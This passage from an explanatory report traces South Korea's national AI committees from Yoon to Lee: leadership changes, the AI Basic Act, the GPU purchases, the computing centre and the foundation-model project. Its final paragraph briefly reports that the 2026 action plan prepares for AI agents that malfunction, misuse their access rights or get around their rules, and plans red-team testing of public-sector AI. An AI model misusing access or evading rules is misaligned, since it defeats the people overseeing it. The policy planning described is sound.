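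In March 2026 he made a more modest proposal for other universities, recommending that they experiment with changing 10 per cent of what they did. For example, a university could teach at least a tenth of its undergraduates through personalised instruction, with AI support, online courses or periods abroad. He said that changing even 5 per cent would make a large competitive difference. He chose a small share because he thought large institutions, including Harvard and Stanford, could not change everything at once.

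Yeom gave no results to support this, such as a comparison of what students learned under the two systems. He was also recommending the model of the university he runs, which began with unusual advantages. In 2023 he said that the founder of the furniture company Hanssem was contributing 300 billion won, enough to run Taejae for about ten years, and that the university would admit 200 students a year. With all four years full, that comes to nearly 40 million won per student per year before tuition, a budget that a large university would find harder to copy than the discussion classes.

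Yeom's emphasis on retraining people who already have jobs is more recent. In 2023 he mentioned courses for companies mainly as something Taejae could sell. By July 2026 retraining was one of his main reasons for opening a graduate school of AI and future strategy, due to start that September with programmes for finance and the arts. He told the *Electronic Times* that education should start from a person's own field, and that the country needed people who understood their fields deeply enough to see how AI could change them.

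## What became of the committee and its plans after the change of government?

President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and acting presidents took over his duties, including chairing the National AI Committee. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung on 3 June. Lee's government replaced the committee in September but went ahead with its largest planned purchases.

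### The end of Yeom's term

Yeom's term ended on 4 September 2025 at the latest. A decree that took effect that day created the National AI Strategy Committee and ended the terms of everyone on the old committee, about a year before Yeom's two-year term was due to end. He may have left earlier, but there is no known announcement of a resignation or dismissal. If he stayed to the end, he spent his last three months as vice-chair under Lee, who chaired the committee as president.

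It is also unclear who did the vice-chair's work that summer. The new government was making its AI policy outside the committee. In June, Lee chose Bae Kyunghoon, the head of LG AI Research and a member of Yeom's committee, as science minister. He also appointed Ha Jung-woo of the internet company Naver to a new post in the presidential office, senior secretary for AI and future planning, as Ahn (2025) reported in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*. On 1 July the National Planning Committee, which was drafting Lee's programme, set up a task force to bring together the government's AI plans, much the same work that Yoon had created the National AI Committee to do. The task force met twelve times in two weeks, according to Financial News' *Gukjeongwi Begins to Materialize AI National Agenda Planning and Policy Vision* (2025).

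### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached Yoon. The Act gave the committee a basis in statute, but it did not take effect until 22 January 2026, more than four months after the committee ended. Yeom's committee had only ever been based on a decree, so a second decree was enough to end it. The legal scholar Kim had warned of this weakness in 2024. If the Act had taken effect earlier, it would probably have slowed the change rather than prevented it, since Lee's party held a majority in the Assembly and could have amended the law.

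The Assembly did amend it. The title of Article 7, as revised on 20 January 2026, is the Korean name of the National AI Strategy Committee (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The English translation calls it the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy". The next three articles cover the committee's functions, members' conflicts of interest and subcommittees. A future president would need the Assembly's consent to abolish the committee.

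### What the 2025 decree changed

Lee had promised during the campaign to strengthen the National AI Committee and to lead AI policy himself. The law firm Shin & Kim describes the decree and the new name as following up on that promise. According to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026), a set of slides by Korea University professor Kim Don-jeong, Lee's list of 123 national tasks, published in September 2025, also included a stronger role for the "National AI Committee". So the government presented the new body as a stronger version of the old one.

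| | National AI Committee | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 45 | Up to 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three |
| Private vice-chair | Part-time | Full-time |
| Ministers added | – | Defence, health, environment, labour, small business |
| Powers added | – | Setting a national vision and long-term strategy, coordinating between ministries, checking how policies are carried out |
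| Officials inside ministries | – | A council of chief AI officers, drawn from vice-ministers and deputy heads of local governments |

The additions suggest that the drafters saw gaps in the earlier committee. Yeom had been a part-time vice-chair with no authority over the ministries and no network of senior officials responsible for AI within them.

The National AI Committee was promised progress reports every six months in February 2025. These were a partial exception, but they were to cover only one plan, while the 2025 decree covers AI policy in general. There is no known record of the first report.

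### The new powers in use

The main product of the new National AI Strategy Committee is the *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or "Korea AI Action Plan", which covers 2026–2028. The committee drafted it in about a hundred meetings over three months and presented it to some 330 organisations before completing it in February 2026. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. The plan of February 2025 was less detailed, though it set dates for its large projects. The items in the new plan are still called "policy recommendations", but the plan states that ministries must carry them out.

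The first review came in May 2026. Thirty-one ministries and agencies assessed themselves, and experts in the subcommittees then checked the results. They found 288 of the 326 items (88 per cent) on course, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), whose translation gets Bae's name wrong. But only 81 items had been due by the end of March, so for most of the rest, "on course" meant that a ministry had not yet fallen behind.

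Bae chaired the meeting that reviewed these results. He was standing in for Im Moon-young, the full-time vice-chair, who had resigned two days earlier to run for the National Assembly. Bae's ministry was responsible for 121 of the recommendations, more than a third of the total and more than any other ministry, so he was temporarily leading the body that checked his own ministry's work.

The post had no permanent holder until 30 August. *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (MLex, 2026) reports that Ha, who had left the presidential office in April to run for the Assembly and lost, then became vice-chair. Earlier that month, *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (Park, 2026) described worries in industry and universities that the long vacancies were holding back policy and overseas projects. Although the job had been made full-time, Im held it for about eight months,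 less time than Yeom probably spent as part-time vice-chair.

In September 2026 Ha argued that the committee had real power. He had chaired a subcommittee of the Digital Platform Government committee, which he regarded as purely advisory. He said the new body could evaluate ministries and review their budget planning, and that its outside experts could help settle disputes, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*. Ha had been in the post for a week and was presenting the committee's achievements, so his account is better evidence of how the committee was meant to work than of how it worked in practice.

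The committee was not solely responsible for coordination. Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다*, wrote that after the August appointments the presidential office would coordinate the ministries, the committee would set long-term strategy, and the science ministry would carry it out. The president's AI secretary also chaired the council of chief AI officers while the action plan was being drafted. Some of the limits on Yeom's post may therefore have come less from the wording of the 2024 decree than from the position of any such committee between a president's staff and the ministries that spend the money.

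### The 10,000 chips

The link between the old committee's plans and what followed is clearest for the GPUs. In April 2025 the ministries' follow-up paper set aside 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 of them, under the committee's February plan. The supplementary budget went through in May, before the election. In July, under Lee, the science ministry announced that it would buy 13,000 for the same sum through three cloud companies. The OECD's database entry, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), gives the figures for each company:

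| Company | GPUs | Of which for government use |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 (B200) | 6,120 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 (H200) | 2,296 |
| Kakao | 2,424 (B200) | 2,040 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 |

The other 2,680 chips were for the companies' own operations. The government therefore got roughly the 10,000 it had planned, at about 140 million won each, rather than 30 per cent more. This probably also explains why Asia Business Daily reported in May 2026 that the government had distributed 13,000 GPUs, but listed shares that add up to 10,000: 4,000 for companies, universities and research institutes, 3,000 for national projects and 3,000 for foundation models.

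Lee's government then went well beyond the February plan. In August 2025 Bae said that Korea had two to three years to develop AI that could compete with China's on equal terms. He brought forward a goal of 50,000 GPUs and promised up to 37,000 by the end of 2026, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Minister Baek Kyung Hoon*. The 37,000 consisted of the 13,000 already ordered, 9,000 for the national supercomputer and 15,000 more. The action plan calls for at least 50,000 by the end of 2028. It also requires the science ministry to survey the GPUs already in the country, so the government set these targets without an up-to-date count.

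At the committee's anniversary event, Ha called the GPUs its most important achievement of the first year. He admitted that ordinary citizens could not yet see results, but said start-up founders and developers who had lacked chips were benefiting. Shin Jin-woo, a KAIST professor who chairs one of the new subcommittees, said a robot model developed in Korea that year had outperformed Nvidia's, and asked for more GPUs. Both were speaking for the committee, and Money Today reports no figures on how heavily researchers were using the chips or what they had produced with them.

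### The computing centre

The National AI Computing Center also survived the change of government, under the same name and ministry. The April 2025 timetable called for the joint public-private company to be set up by October of that year, work on the project to start in November and the centre to open by 2027. In August 2026 Park listed the start of construction among the science ministry's recent steps. That left less than a year and a half to meet the opening date. None of the GPUs distributed so far came from the centre; they were in the cloud companies' own data centres.

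The commitment to Korean-made chips, which the ministries had already softened to "up to" half of the centre's capacity, weakened further. The action plan's recommendation on these chips gives no share. It calls for the science ministry to work out by the end of 2026 how to introduce Korean AI chips, and to obtain them in stages by the end of 2030.

### The World Best LLM project

The World Best LLM project continued as the independent AI foundation model project, where "independent" means that Korean teams develop the models themselves instead of building on foreign ones. Its scale appears to have stayed about the same. *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, Jang Ji-yeon's policy paper on Lee's AI programme, puts spending on foundation models at about 530 billion won up to 2027. Over three years, that is about 177 billion a year, a little less than the 193.6 billion the ministries had budgeted for 2025.

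By May 2026, the project had received 3,000 government GPUs, which also fits the earlier plan for teams to move from rented chips to government-owned ones that year. But at 2,000 H100s per company, as in the February example, 3,000 chips would be enough for only one and a half companies, or somewhat more if they were B200s.

By September 2026 some of the companies had made their models available on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers worldwide access to models from many firms. Ha cited this as a sign of progress. Being on OpenRouter means that people abroad can use the models, but it doesn't show how many do, or whether any of the models has reached the world rank promised in the project's original name.

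### Shared goals without a documented link

Other similarities between the old and new plans are harder to interpret. At the launch of the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025, Lee said that becoming one of the top three AI powers was "not just a hopeful slogan" but a survival strategy, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). Yoon had set the same goal, and Lee's reported remarks did not include a way of measuring it either. Lee put more weight on access for everyone, protecting disadvantaged groups and spreading AI industries beyond the capital. According to the action plan, its origins lie in this launch, not in the earlier committee.

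Like the February 2025 plan, which included an AGI programme, the action plan aims beyond language models. It recommends setting up a National Superintelligence Research Institute by the end of 2026, citing large American research programmes and the small, scattered projects of Korean laboratories. The institute has no known connection to the earlier programme, and Korean officials could easily have arrived at both proposals by watching the same foreign competitors.

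The action plan contains much about the dangers of AI that the February 2025 plan did not. It calls for the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare by the end of 2026 for AI agents that malfunction, misuse their access rights or get around their rules. The National Intelligence Service is to build a system by mid-2027 in which outside specialists attack public-sector AI to find its weaknesses. It is also to work with other agencies on the risk that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
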